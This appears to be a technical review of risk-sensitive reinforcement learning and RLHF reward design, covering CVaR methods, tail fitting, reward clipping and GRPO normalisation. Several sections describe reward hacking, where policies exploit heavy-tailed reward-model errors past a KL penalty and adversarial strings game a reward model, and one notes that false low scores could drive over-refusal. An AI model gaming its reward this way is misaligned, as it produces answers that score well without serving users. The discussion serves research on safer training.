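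The theorem doesn't cover step 4, which tracks the current policy's VaR, not the best policy's. In the gamble with the ordinary payoff of +20, an agent that already gambles more than about 99% of the time has a VaR of 20 at the 1% level. The cap then rises towards 20, where it has no effect, and the agent goes on maximising the mean. If the agent starts by choosing each action half the time, the VaR is 0.5 and the cap is correct.

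Mead and colleagues compared their method, return capping, with the standard CVaR update and with CVaR-PPO, which applies PPO only to the worst episodes. In a betting game, the agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. Betting everything each time gives the highest average, a gain of about 252 tokens, but loses all 16 in 74% of games. The objective was to maximize CVaR at 20%. With the standard update, the agent learned to bet almost nothing, so its CVaR was near zero. Return capping did better than both other methods.

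In a driving task, the agent chose between road types. A stretch of highway took 1, 2 or 18 units of time, while a lane always took 7 or 8. With α = 5%, return capping and CVaR-PPO performed about equally well, except that two of the eight CVaR-PPO runs never learned to reach the destination. Mead and colleagues left those two out of their main comparison. Agents trained with the standard update took much longer to learn.

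They made the guarded maze harder by removing the 32-point limit on step penalties, so that wandering was no longer better than the short path. With six runs per method and α = 5%, the results were:

| Method | Long, safe path | Short path | Never reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR-PPO | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Standard CVaR update | 0 | 0 | 6 |

In a simpler version of the maze, with separate squares and α = 20%, CVaR-PPO always found the safe path too, but needed about twice as many steps.

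The outcome in both mazes depended heavily on the minimum cap. The theoretically correct value, the VaR of the best policy, worked worst because the agent settled on the short path before it discovered the long one. A lower minimum worked better. In a modified moon-landing game, the best minimum was the CVaR of an agent trained to maximize mean return. That agent had to be trained first, which took another 400,000 steps.

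These results are encouraging for risks of moderate frequency, but none of the tasks had a one-in-a-thousand disaster. The guard appears in one episode out of five, and a highway is slow three times out of ten, so every batch contains plenty of bad outcomes.

Muni and colleagues call reward capping heuristic, but their method is closely related. Without discounting, its per-step reward is identical to Mead and colleagues' adjusted reward. It learns values for a grid of thresholds and picks the best, rather than estimating one cap during training, so it can't get stuck with the wrong cap. Muni and colleagues prove that the method converges, with an error that shrinks as the grid of thresholds becomes finer. They tested it with 5,000 thresholds on a small grid of craters, where a lower α led the agent to take a longer route and fall less often. They have not yet tried it with neural networks.

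### Whole episodes and single steps

So far CVaR has referred to the return of a whole episode. Some methods apply it at every step instead, which is easier to compute but answers a different question. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, write this nested version as

CVaR_α[ R₀ + γ CVaR_α[ R₁ + γ CVaR_α[ R₂ + … ] ] ]

With nested CVaR, the agent assumes at each step that the outcome will again fall in the worst fraction α. Suppose α is 1% and the agent has to take the risky action 100 times in a row, with no discounting. The average total is about −900. The worst 1% of episodes contain about 1.5 disasters each, so the whole-episode CVaR is about −14,700. The nested CVaR is 100 × (−999.1), or about −99,900, which is roughly the total for an episode with ten disasters.

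Gagne and Dayan show the same effect when a disaster ends the episode. If each step has a 5% chance of ending the episode before a final reward, a nested CVaR at 10% treats that chance as 50%. In a grid with a lava pit, their nested agent walked straight to the far edge before turning towards the goal.

In the whole-episode version, the best action can depend on the past as well as the current state, because what the agent has already gained or lost affects whether a further loss would put the episode among the worst. Mead and colleagues handle this by including the running total of gains and losses in what the agent observes. A distributional agent that picks the action with the best CVaR at each state ignores the past. Muni and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Lim and Malik that such agents learn policies that are optimal for neither version.

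Another approach tracks a changing risk level instead of the running total, and researchers relied on it for years. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) refuted it with a small example where the method estimates a CVaR of 100 for actions whose true CVaR is 0. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace such errors to how the method divides the worst outcomes among the possible next states, since the divisions chosen at different steps can contradict each other. They also construct a task where no single policy of this kind is optimal for every initial risk level, and advise training a separate policy for each level.

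### Fitting a distribution to the tail

An estimate of CVaR at a very low level α uses very little of the data. With 2,000 episodes and α = 0.2%, it uses only the four worst returns. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024) instead estimates the tail from a larger number of moderately bad outcomes.

Their method relies on a theorem from extreme value theory. For many distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, which has a scale σ and a shape ξ. A larger ξ means a heavier tail. If X is the loss and s = P(X > u)/α, the average of the worst fraction α of losses is approximately

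u + σ/(1 − ξ) · [ 1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ ]

The program tries thresholds between the 79th and 98th percentiles, so with 2,000 episodes it fits the curve to between 40 and 420 losses. In simulations where this distribution was exactly right, the method found the best policy faster than plain averaging, especially with the heaviest tails. But the method needed a separate set of simulations for every policy parameter, which ruled out neural networks.

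Pérez Mendoza and Godin removed this restriction in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (October 2026). They calculate σ and ξ from the mean and variance of the excess losses. This makes the whole estimate differentiable, so a single backward pass, with the threshold held fixed, gives the gradient for all the network's weights. If no threshold gives an acceptable fit, the program uses the ordinary CVaR estimate.

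Two networks were trained to hedge a stock option by trading the stock once a day for 63 days. The stock started at 100 and the option paid out only above 140, which usually required a rare upward jump. Both networks minimised the average of the worst 0.1% of losses, one using the ordinary estimate of that average and the other using the fitted tail. The table compares their hedging losses.

| Test | Statistic | Ordinary estimate | Fitted tail |
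|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 ordinary paths | Mean | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| | 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| | Largest | 50.09 | 48.80 |
| 3,000 extreme paths | Mean | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| | 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| | Largest | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The extreme paths were those on which the option's payoff was in the top 0.1%. The fitted-tail network kept its advantage on these paths with training sets of 50,000 to 400,000 paths, though neither network clearly improved with more data. Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution that the gain on extreme paths doesn't imply an equal reduction in overall risk. In a separate comparison over four runs, the two methods ended with similar CVaR on validation data, and the fitted tail mainly made early training faster and steadier.

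Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the same distribution in a safety constraint. Before comparing the expected cost with the limit d, they add a margin taken from a high quantile of the fitted tail:

expected cost + tail margin ≤ d

On simulated navigation and movement tasks with a cost limit of 25, the agent stayed within the limit and earned about as much reward as a standard constrained method. On one task, 10 samples were enough for the fit. The published learning curves show average costs, so readers can't tell from them how often single episodes went far over the limit.

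All three methods assume that moderately bad outcomes indicate how bad the extreme ones will be. This is reasonable for market losses, but it fails in the test gamble, where no outcome falls between +1 and −10,000. Until the first disaster, every reward is +1, so there is no tail to fit. Clipping would undermine these methods even for market losses, because the curve would be fitted to the clipped data.

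### The case for maximising the mean

None of this is necessary in the test gamble, where an agent that learned the true mean would already choose the safe option. If training has replaced the mean with another statistic, the direct solution is to restore the mean.

Risk aversion can also greatly reduce average reward. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 100 with probability 0.99 and 0.4 otherwise. An agent that maximises CVaR at 1% chooses the first, giving up about 98.5 points on average to avoid a 1% chance of getting 0.1 less.

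The mean multiplies each outcome's value by its probability, so a loss of 10,000 counts 10,000 times as much as an equally likely loss of 1. Godbout and Durand object that the mean weights outcomes only by their likelihood and ignores their value. That is true of the weights, but an outcome's value still affects the mean because it is multiplied by the weight.

Muni and colleagues make a better argument, using the examples of a car that shortens the average journey by accepting a small chance of a collision and a treatment plan that improves average outcomes but harms a minority of patients. Both could be optimal on average and still be unacceptable. For the car, someone who defends maximizing the average return can reply that the reward penalizes collisions too little and that the designer should increase the penalty. This reply works less well for the patients, because the objection there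 is to who bears the harm. Unless the reward includes everything that would be lost, the reply also fails when a single disaster would end the whole project, because later gains could never make up for it.

Risk aversion makes an agent less sensitive to an underestimate of the danger. In the test gamble, an agent that maximizes the mean switches to the safe action when it estimates the probability of disaster at one in 20,000, while an agent that maximizes CVaR at 1% switches at one in two million. But both agents need to have seen a disaster. In 37% of samples of 1,000 risky tries, no disaster occurs, and the estimated mean and CVaR are both +1.

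## Rewards learned from human preferences

In the examples so far, the reward reflected the full size of a disaster, and a later step in training removed that information. Language models often have no such reward to begin with. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns from these choices to score answers. Training then adjusts the language model, which is the policy, to produce answers that score higher. These scores can fail to reflect the size of a disaster even before any clipping.

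### From choices to scores

A reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. The standard way to train it, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, uses the Bradley-Terry model. This turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(people prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

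Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. If people preferred an answer with score r_w to one with score r_l, the loss is

−ln σ(r_w − r_l)

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 3 gives the higher-scoring one a 95% chance. Only the gap matters (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026). Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, note that adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would leave the fit unchanged, so a score of 2 can be good on one prompt and bad on another.

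A choice between two answers shows which one a person prefers but not by how much. If 95% of people prefer one answer to another, the reward gap that best fits the Bradley-Terry model is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, whether the rejected answer is boring or deadly. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry formula from a more general model in which the quality of each answer is uncertain. In this derivation, the probability of preferring one answer is σ(μ/s), where σ is the logistic function, μ is the average difference in quality and s is the scale of the uncertainty. The choices determine only the ratio μ/s, so a large reward gap shows that people choose consistently but doesn't show how much is at stake.

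The gradient also shrinks as the gap grows. The loss pushes the gap upward with a gradient of size 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.5 at a gap of 0, 0.047 at 3 and 0.000045 at 10. Suppose people always reject a certain answer, and training adjusts its gap directly with a step size of 1. The gap then takes about 22,000 updates to reach 10 and about 485 million to reach 20.

### A dangerous answer and a poor one

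Suppose a user asks how much of a medicine to take. The table compares four possible answers. Its third column gives the scores that best fit the annotators' choices, with the score of the full, correct answer set to 1.

| Answer | Share of annotators who prefer the full, correct answer | Learned score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full and correct | – | 1 | 1 |
| Correct but cautious | 62% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
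| Vague and unhelpful | 95% | −1.9 | −2 |
| Fluent, with a lethal dose | 99% | −3.6 | −10,000 |

The dangerous answer scores less than two points below the vague one. Now suppose the policy can answer in a confident style, which gives the full answer 99.9% of the time and the lethal dose otherwise, or in a cautious style. These are the two actions of the test gamble. With the learned scores, the confident style averages

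0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−3.6) = 0.995

and the policy prefers it to the cautious 0.5.

The two styles would tie only if the dangerous answer scored −499, 500 points below the full answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap that large means annotators prefer the lethal dose about once in 10²¹⁷ comparisons. Comparisons with intermediate answers can also produce the gap, but that would take about 109 steps, with 99% of annotators preferring each answer to the next.

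### Adding magnitude

One way to record magnitude is to ask annotators how much better the chosen answer is and to turn their rating into a margin m:

−ln σ(r_w − r_l − m)

With a margin of m, the gap between the two answers' scores can grow by another m points before the gradient fades. Meta used a loss of this kind for its Llama 2 models. However, a margin of 3 would lower the dangerous answer's score by only about three more points, and in the example it needs to fall by hundreds.

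Scoring safety separately makes it possible to limit how much helpfulness can make up for harm. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Adding the two raw scores would let a strength in one make up for a failure in the other. Suppose an answer beats a reference answer 99.9% of the time on helpfulness but only 0.1% of the time on harmlessness. Its raw scores sum to zero, the same as for an answer that wins half the time on both. They instead add the logarithms of the two probabilities, which amounts to multiplying the probabilities. The product is about 0.001 for the first answer and 0.25 for the second. This product is the probability that an answer is good on both counts if the two judgments are independent.

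Designers can also add a penalty by hand. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* recommends subtracting a fixed amount from the score of any answer that lacks an end marker. A program could similarly subtract 10,000 from the score of an answer confirmed to contain a lethal dose, but the penalty would keep its full size only if later processing of the scores didn't reduce it.

### Whitening, clipping and bending the scores

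Training programs often process the scores before they calculate advantages. OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* describes an option to whiten them by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation. OpenRLHF also clamps raw rewards to between −10 and 10 by default. Most Bradley-Terry scores lie well inside that range, but the library also accepts rewards from a designer's own function. A penalty of −10,000 from such a function would become −10 unless the designer changed the setting.

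Other methods bend the scale. Wang and colleagues use a log-sigmoid of the score relative to a reference score for the same prompt:

ln σ(r − r_ref)

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the sigmoid σ(r − r_ref), averaged over several reference answers, as the reward. For each reference answer, the sigmoid is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the new answer beats it.

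The next table shows each treatment applied to the test gamble, assuming the scores include the full −10,000. The running statistics come from the risky action, and the reference score is 0.5.

| Treatment | Risky action, average | Safe action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitening | 0 | 0.03 | Safe |
| Clamp to −10 and 10 | 0.989 | 0.5 | Risky |
| Clip to one standard deviation around the mean | 0.67 | 0.5 | Risky |
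| Ceiling of 5, no floor | −9.0 | 0.5 | Safe |
| Log-sigmoid | −10.5 | −0.69 | Safe |
| Sigmoid | 0.62 | 0.5 | Risky |

Far below the reference, the log-sigmoid is almost a straight line, so an answer that is 5 points worse loses about 5 points of reward. Above the reference, it levels off towards zero. The log-sigmoid therefore acts as a smooth return cap and makes the policy somewhat averse to risk. The policy's choice switches at a loss of about 219, compared with 499 for the plain average.

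The sigmoid levels off at both ends. Moving from 5 to 10 points below the reference lowers the reward by only 0.007, and no answer can score below zero. A policy trained on the sigmoid maximises how often it beats the reference, so an answer that recommends a lethal dose counts as one lost comparison, the same as a dull answer. In the gamble, the policy would choose the safe action only if the probability of disaster were above about 20%, however large the loss.

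How the log-sigmoid treats low scores matters only if the scores distinguish disasters from ordinary failures. With the learned score of −3.6, the log-sigmoid gives the confident style an average of −0.48 and the cautious style −0.69, so training still favors the riskier, confident style.

### How the shapes perform

Both teams wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without giving better answers. Wang and colleagues point out that raw scores strongly favor tiny improvements to answers that are already very good. For example, one answer might beat the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. At a typical setting of the training objective, raw scores multiply the second answer's probability relative to the first by about 10, while log-sigmoid scores multiply it by about 1.01.

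In their experiments, the reference score for helpfulness was the 85th percentile of scores from the model before RLHF, and for harmlessness it was the score of a stock refusal. The log-sigmoid gave higher win rates than raw scores at every distance from the starting model. It also produced fewer very low and very high scores, and fewer shortcuts such as telling users to consult a professional. Without a reference score for each prompt, the log-sigmoid did worse than no transformation. The drop in low scores is encouraging, but the scores came from the same reward model the policy was trained on, so they would not reveal harms that the reward model overlooked.

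Fu and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma2-2B, with PPO and compared its answers with those it gave before RLHF. Another language model judged the answers, and the win rates below are adjusted for length.

| Treatment of the scores | Win rate after one pass through the data |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Whitening | 0.03% |
| Clip to one standard deviation around the mean | 0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
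| Rescaling to 0–1 by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% |

The sigmoid did best, but rescaling came close. Like Pop-Art in the Atari experiments, rescaling is linear at any given moment, so it would keep the right order of actions in the test gamble. However, its win rate fell during a second pass, while the sigmoid's stayed high.

The log-sigmoid's unlimited low end may not explain its weaker result, because the two methods also used different reference scores. Fu and colleagues do argue for limiting scores in both directions, because large rewards make returns vary more and destabilise the value network. Consistent with this, the sigmoid helped less with an algorithm that has no value network and instead normalises scores within groups of answers. On one model trained that way, Qwen3-4B-Base, raw scores did slightly better, with a win rate of about 84% against 81%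 for the sigmoid.

### Why high scores need a limit

RLHF programs usually also penalise the policy for moving away from the model it started from. If π is the policy and π₀ the starting model, training maximises

average score − β × KL(π, π₀), where KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(y) ln( π(y)/π₀(y) )

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is large if the policy often gives answers that the starting model almost never gave. Engineers hope that penalizing this divergence keeps the policy to answers that the reward model can score accurately.

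Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that limiting a policy's KL divergence from the starting model can fail to stop it from exploiting errors in the learned score. They write the score as true usefulness plus an error. If the scores have a heavy upper tail under the starting model, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. When the error causes the heavy tail and usefulness has a light one, these policies are no more useful than the starting model.

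Such a policy behaves normally nearly all the time and very rarely gives an answer with an enormous error. Suppose it raises the probability of errors above some level t to 100/t, which adds at least about 100 to the average score. The cost depends on how rare those errors were in the starting model:

| Probability of an error above t | t | Share of such answers in the new policy | KL divergence |
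|---|---|---|---|
| t⁻³ (heavy tail) | 10,000 | 1% | 0.22 |
| t⁻³ (heavy tail) | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.003 |
| e⁻ᵗ (light tail) | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
| e⁻ᵗ (light tail) | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

With the heavy tail, the penalty for the same gain shrinks as the policy chooses rarer and more extreme errors, while with the light tail it stays at 100.

The blog post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* warns that such a policy could be hard to tell from the starting model. A commenter objected that training would have to sample some of the extreme answers, and that their scores would make them easy to catch. This is a good objection for current training, where engineers can inspect individual scores. Kwa and colleagues stress that these policies are only one way to score well, and that training may not find them.

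They then tested whether the scores from two open reward models had heavy tails. Scores for 16,000 answers from a chat model looked roughly normal, while scores for random text were ambiguous for one of the two models. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03, too small a gain to justify the divergence.

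More recent work shows that training itself can produce the heavy tail. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) agree that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But they also trained a policy to attack Skywork-Reward-V2, a current open reward model, by searching for token sequences that score well even when they make no sense. With a KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. The score from a second reward model, not used in training, first rose and then fell. The attack was easier than one on an ordinary training program because it hid the prompt from the reward model.

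Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in an answer's probability more heavily. In the heavy-tailed example above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 rises from 18 to 23 between the two rows, while the KL divergence falls almost to zero. In the attack experiment, using the Rényi divergence weakened the upper tail, and the second model's score levelled off instead of falling.

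### A ceiling without a floor

Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward also prevents the problem. Their definition of a heavy tail concerns only high scores, so an upper bound is enough. If no score can exceed C, the average can't either, however low some scores are.

A floor would add little protection, because the KL divergence heavily penalises a policy for giving answers that the starting model never gave, but hardly penalises it for dropping answers. Dropping a behaviour that has a probability of 0.001 adds only −ln(0.999), or about 0.001, to the divergence. The penalty therefore does little to stop a policy from learning to avoid a rare disaster, provided the score still reflects how bad the disaster is.

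Fu and colleagues' experiments support the ceiling. Capping each score at 5 reduced reward hacking, and lower ceilings worked better. The reward model's estimated probability that a response beats the reference stopped tracking the judge's verdicts above about 0.8. That probability corresponds to a score 1.4 points above the reference, which suggests setting the ceiling about that far above each prompt's reference score. OpenRLHF's clamp takes separate lower and upper limits, so a designer can lower the floor and keep the ceiling.

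A one-sided cap leaves very low scores unclipped, so they can still disturb the value network, and false low scores keep their full effect. If the reward model wrongly gives a harmless answer −10,000, the policy will avoid that answer and may refuse whole classes of questions. This is usually less harmful than a hidden disaster, but it makes mistakes in the preference data matter more.

### When annotators disagree

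Fu and colleagues had two people judge the same 200 pairs of answers, and the two agreed on 78% of them. If every disagreement came from a random mistake, each person would be wrong about one time in eight.

Outlier-robust preference learning builds such slips into the fit. A simple version assumes that a fraction ε of the labels are the wrong way round, so that the probability of a recorded choice is

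(1 − ε) σ(gap) + ε (1 − σ(gap))

Suppose 100 annotators compare a fluent answer with a plainer one. The fluent answer contains a dangerous error that only five of them notice, and the other 95 prefer it. The ordinary fit scores the fluent answer 2.9 points higher. With an assumed labeling error rate of ε = 4%, the gap widens to 4.5 points. With ε = 5%, it grows without limit, because the model treats all five votes against the fluent answer as labeling mistakes.

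Even the ordinary fit is wrong here, because it depends on how many raters prefer each answer and ignores how strongly they prefer it. If the five would rate the fluent answer 10,000 points worse and the other 95 would rate it one point better, it is about 499 points worse on average, even though most raters prefer it.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proposed distributional preference learning, which keeps the disagreement by predicting a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A cautious designer can then rank answers by a low quantile. In the example, the 1% quantile could reflect the five objections, but the 10% quantile would miss them. The method still learns from pairwise choices, so it can show that some people object but not how much harm they expect. It also can't distinguish a careful annotator from a careless one who produced the same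 label. Someone has to read the answer or ask the annotators for their reasons to find that out.

### Tail weighting and corrupted labels

A designer who wants to protect against rare harms might train on CVaR with a reward learned from preferences. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) analyses this approach when some of the preference labels are false. In each of K episodes, a person compares the agent's behaviour with a fixed reference. An adversary who sees the true label can flip up to C labels across all episodes. The reward is a weighted sum of d known features.

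For their algorithm, the total shortfall in CVaR compared with the best policy grows at most in proportion to

(d/s) √(K/α) + dC/(sα)

apart from logarithmic factors and smaller terms. Here α is the CVaR level and s is the smallest slope of the preference curve over all possible behaviours. Going from the plain average (α = 100%) to the worst 1% multiplies the first term by 10 and the second, which comes from the flipped labels, by 100. An error in the estimated reward of a tail outcome gets the same extra weight, up to 1/α, as the outcome itself.

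Magnitude is lost again through the slope s, which shrinks as the reward gap grows. For the Bradley-Terry curve, s is about 0.01 at a gap of 4.6 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10. If the learned reward placed a disaster 10,000 points below the reference, s would be practically zero there and the guarantee would be useless.

To limit the damage from flipped labels, Ni and Lai's algorithm gives less weight to comparisons that involve poorly understood combinations of features. It sets each weight before the label arrives, so the adversary cannot influence it. In tests with four kinds of attack, this consistently reduced the shortfall compared with equal weights. But rare disasters often involve unfamiliar features, so a truthful warning about one may also get little weight at first. The algorithm also plans using the most favourable reward that fits the data so far, so it may try a dangerous action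 again before it has enough comparisons to rule it out.

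## Group-normalised rewards and risk-averse fine-tuning of language models

PPO needs a second network to estimate values, often a copy of the language model with a different final layer. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, avoids this by comparing several answers to the same prompt. It is now a popular way to train models to reason. But its normalisation step removes information about the size of a disaster, even when the reward includes it.

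### How GRPO calculates advantages

For each prompt, the model writes a group of G answers, and a reward model or a checking program scores them. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Every token of the answer gets this same advantage, and the update clips the probability ratio, as in PPO. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that such updates depend more on the answers' relative ranks than on their absolute rewards.

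Consider a group in which one answer is a disaster that scores D points less than the others, which all have equal scores. The group mean is D/G below the common score. The disaster is therefore D(G − 1)/G below the mean, and each other answer is D/G above it. The standard deviation is

√( [ (D(G − 1)/G)² + (G − 1)(D/G)² ] / G ) = D√(G − 1)/G

and dividing by it cancels D:

disaster: −√(G − 1)

each other answer: +1/√(G − 1)

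If one of 16 answers is a disaster and the other 15 score the same, the disaster has an advantage of −3.87 and each of the others has +0.26, whether the disaster loses one point or a billion. Some programs use the sample standard deviation, which gives −3.75 and +0.25.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, prove the general version, in which the other scores need not be equal and the advantages approach these limits as the outlier grows. They also point out that the outlier nearly erases the differences among the other answers' advantages. In a group with a score of −10,000, the advantages of answers scoring 1 and 0.5 differ by only 0.0002.

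The limit on the size of an advantage depends on how many scores the program normalises together. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes agents that act over many steps, where the program pools the scores of all steps in a group. Pooling 200 step scores instead of 4 raises the largest possible advantage from 1.5 to about 14. A disaster then counts for more, but the limit still applies however severe the disaster is.

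### The test gamble in a group of sixteen

The following figures are calculated from the formula, not measured in an experiment. Suppose the model answers a prompt 16 times, 8 times in the risky style and 8 times in the safe style. In the 99.2% of groups where no disaster occurs, the risky answers score 1 and the safe ones 0.5, so the standard deviation is 0.25 and the advantages are +1 and −1 respectively. In nearly all of the remaining 0.8%, one risky answer is a disaster.

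| Treatment of the scores | Summed advantage of the risky answers, no disaster | One disaster | Average over all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centring and division | +8 | −2.07 | about +7.9 |
| Centring only | +2 | about −5,000 | about −38 |

Dividing by each group's standard deviation is enough to reverse what the model learns. The standard deviation is 0.25 in an ordinary group and about 2,420 in a group with a disaster, so the disaster loses nearly all its weight relative to everyday differences in reward. Whitening with a running standard deviation doesn't have this effect, because it divides the rewards in every group by nearly the same number.

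For groups of this kind, disasters would have to make up about 16% of risky answers before the average update discouraged the risky style, however large the loss. Adding more groups to the batch doesn't lower this threshold, because the program normalises each group before combining them. Larger groups lower it, but a group would need about 8,000 answers to bring it down to one in a thousand.

A language model's disasters aren't pure luck, which makes GRPO less dangerous than the gamble suggests. The dangerous dose is in the text, and the tokens that state it get the full −3.87, so the model can learn to avoid that wording without giving up the confident style. But the model also learns from the words before the mistake, and many harmless answers share those words.

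*On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) shows that when several answers begin with the same tokens, the update to those tokens depends on the weighted sum of the answers' advantages. With equal weights, a confident opening shared by the 8 risky answers would therefore get the sums in the table. The original GRPO divides each answer's weight by its length. If the disastrous answer were four times as long as the others, its contribution to the shared opening's sum would shrink to −0.97, while the seven harmless answers would contribute +1.81, so even the group with the disaster would make the confident opening more likely.

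### Pass-or-fail rewards

Much reasoning training uses a simpler reward, in which a program compares the final answer with a known solution and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The reward passed to GRPO therefore doesn't reflect how severe a failure was. On a coding task with a pass-or-fail test, an agent that misnames a variable and one that deletes a customer database can both score 0.

The reward still shows how often the model fails, and here the division works in the opposite direction, giving rare failures more weight. One failure among 16 answers has an advantage of −0.94 after centring and −3.87 after division. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO with such rewards maximises an increasing function of the probability of a correct answer, instead of the probability itself. In the limit of very large groups the function is

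2 arcsin(√p)

where p is the probability of a correct answer. Its slope, 1/√(p(1 − p)), is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 32 at p = 0.999, so preventing a rare failure earns more than an equal improvement on a prompt that the model gets right half the time.

The model can learn from a failure only if one appears in the group. If it fails once in a thousand answers, 98.4% of groups of 16 contain only correct answers, so their rewards are identical and give no training signal. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) analyses adding artificial zero-reward samples to such groups, which gives the correct answers a positive advantage. Adding more zeros increased this advantage but did not improve performance.

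Whether pass-or-fail training leads to the right choice in the test gamble depends on what counts as a pass. If the cautious answer passes, groups without a disaster have no effect, and the few groups that contain a disaster push the model towards the safe style. If the cautious answer fails because it is incomplete, the risky style scores higher in nearly every comparison.

Multiplying all the rewards for dangerous prompts by 1,000 doesn't make failures on those prompts count more under GRPO, as *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows for binary rewards. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. The factor multiplies both, so it cancels. If training subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the factor remains. According to the same paper, the expected GRPO update generally differs from the gradient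 of the original objective, because the standard deviation depends on which answers the model sampled.

### Why programs divide, and which ones have stopped

Fontana and colleagues express ten methods in one formula. Six of them divide by the group's standard deviation: the DeepSeek-R1 version of GRPO, GSPO, CPPO, DAPO, CISPO and GCPO. Dr. GRPO (2025), GTPO and the DeepSeek-V3.2 version of GRPO do not, and GPG uses a different normalising factor.

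The argument for dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards is that it adapts the step size. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) points out that pass-or-fail rewards vary little when the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, and that the division enlarges the update in those cases. But it also makes the update noisier. According to *RAGEN-2* (2026), the minimum variance of the normalised update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so halving the standard deviation of the rewards quadruples that minimum.

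*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) extends the analysis behind Dr. GRPO from pass-or-fail rewards to scores of any size. Dropping the division by the group's standard deviation preserved the true scale of reward differences, and with a Bradley-Terry reward model it improved both the quality and variety of answers. The division made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free.

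*GDPO* (2026) tested the effect of removing the division by the group's standard deviation on a tool-calling task with two rewards, one for correct calls and one for correct format. Over five runs with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, removing it lowered average accuracy from 30.2% to 29.3% and the share of correctly formatted outputs from 76% to zero. The paper's own method normalises each reward separately before adding them, which gave 32.8% accuracy and 81% correct format.

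Normalising each reward separately would still favour the risky answers in the test gamble. Suppose one reward measures helpfulness and another measures safety, and the disastrous answer looks as helpful as the other risky ones. The helpfulness reward gives the risky answers a total advantage of +8 in every group. The safety reward gives them −2.07 in 0.8% of groups and zero in the rest, an average of about −0.016. A designer would have to weight the safety reward about 485 times as heavily as the helpfulness reward to balance the two.

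*RVPO* (2026) replaces the average of the normalised rewards with a soft minimum, so an answer's worst-scoring objective counts most. This stops a high helpfulness score from hiding a low safety score in the same answer. But each score has already been normalised within its group, so in a group of 16 answers the normalised safety score can't fall below −3.87.

Other variants change the divisor or the centre. *TRiMS* (2026) still subtracts the group mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so that groups with one rare success don't produce disproportionately large updates. This keeps disasters in true proportion to everyday differences within a batch, but not between batches. With 64 groups of 16 per batch, about 60% of batches in the test gamble contain no disaster, and these have a far smaller divisor. The risky answers still average about +4.7 per group, turning negative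 only at roughly 500 groups per batch.

*MC-GRPO* (2026) subtracts the group median from each reward and divides by the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that one extreme score barely affects. This is meant to reduce the influence of occasional high rewards on the baseline. A disaster's penalty would keep nearly its full size, because neither the median nor the divisor would move much.

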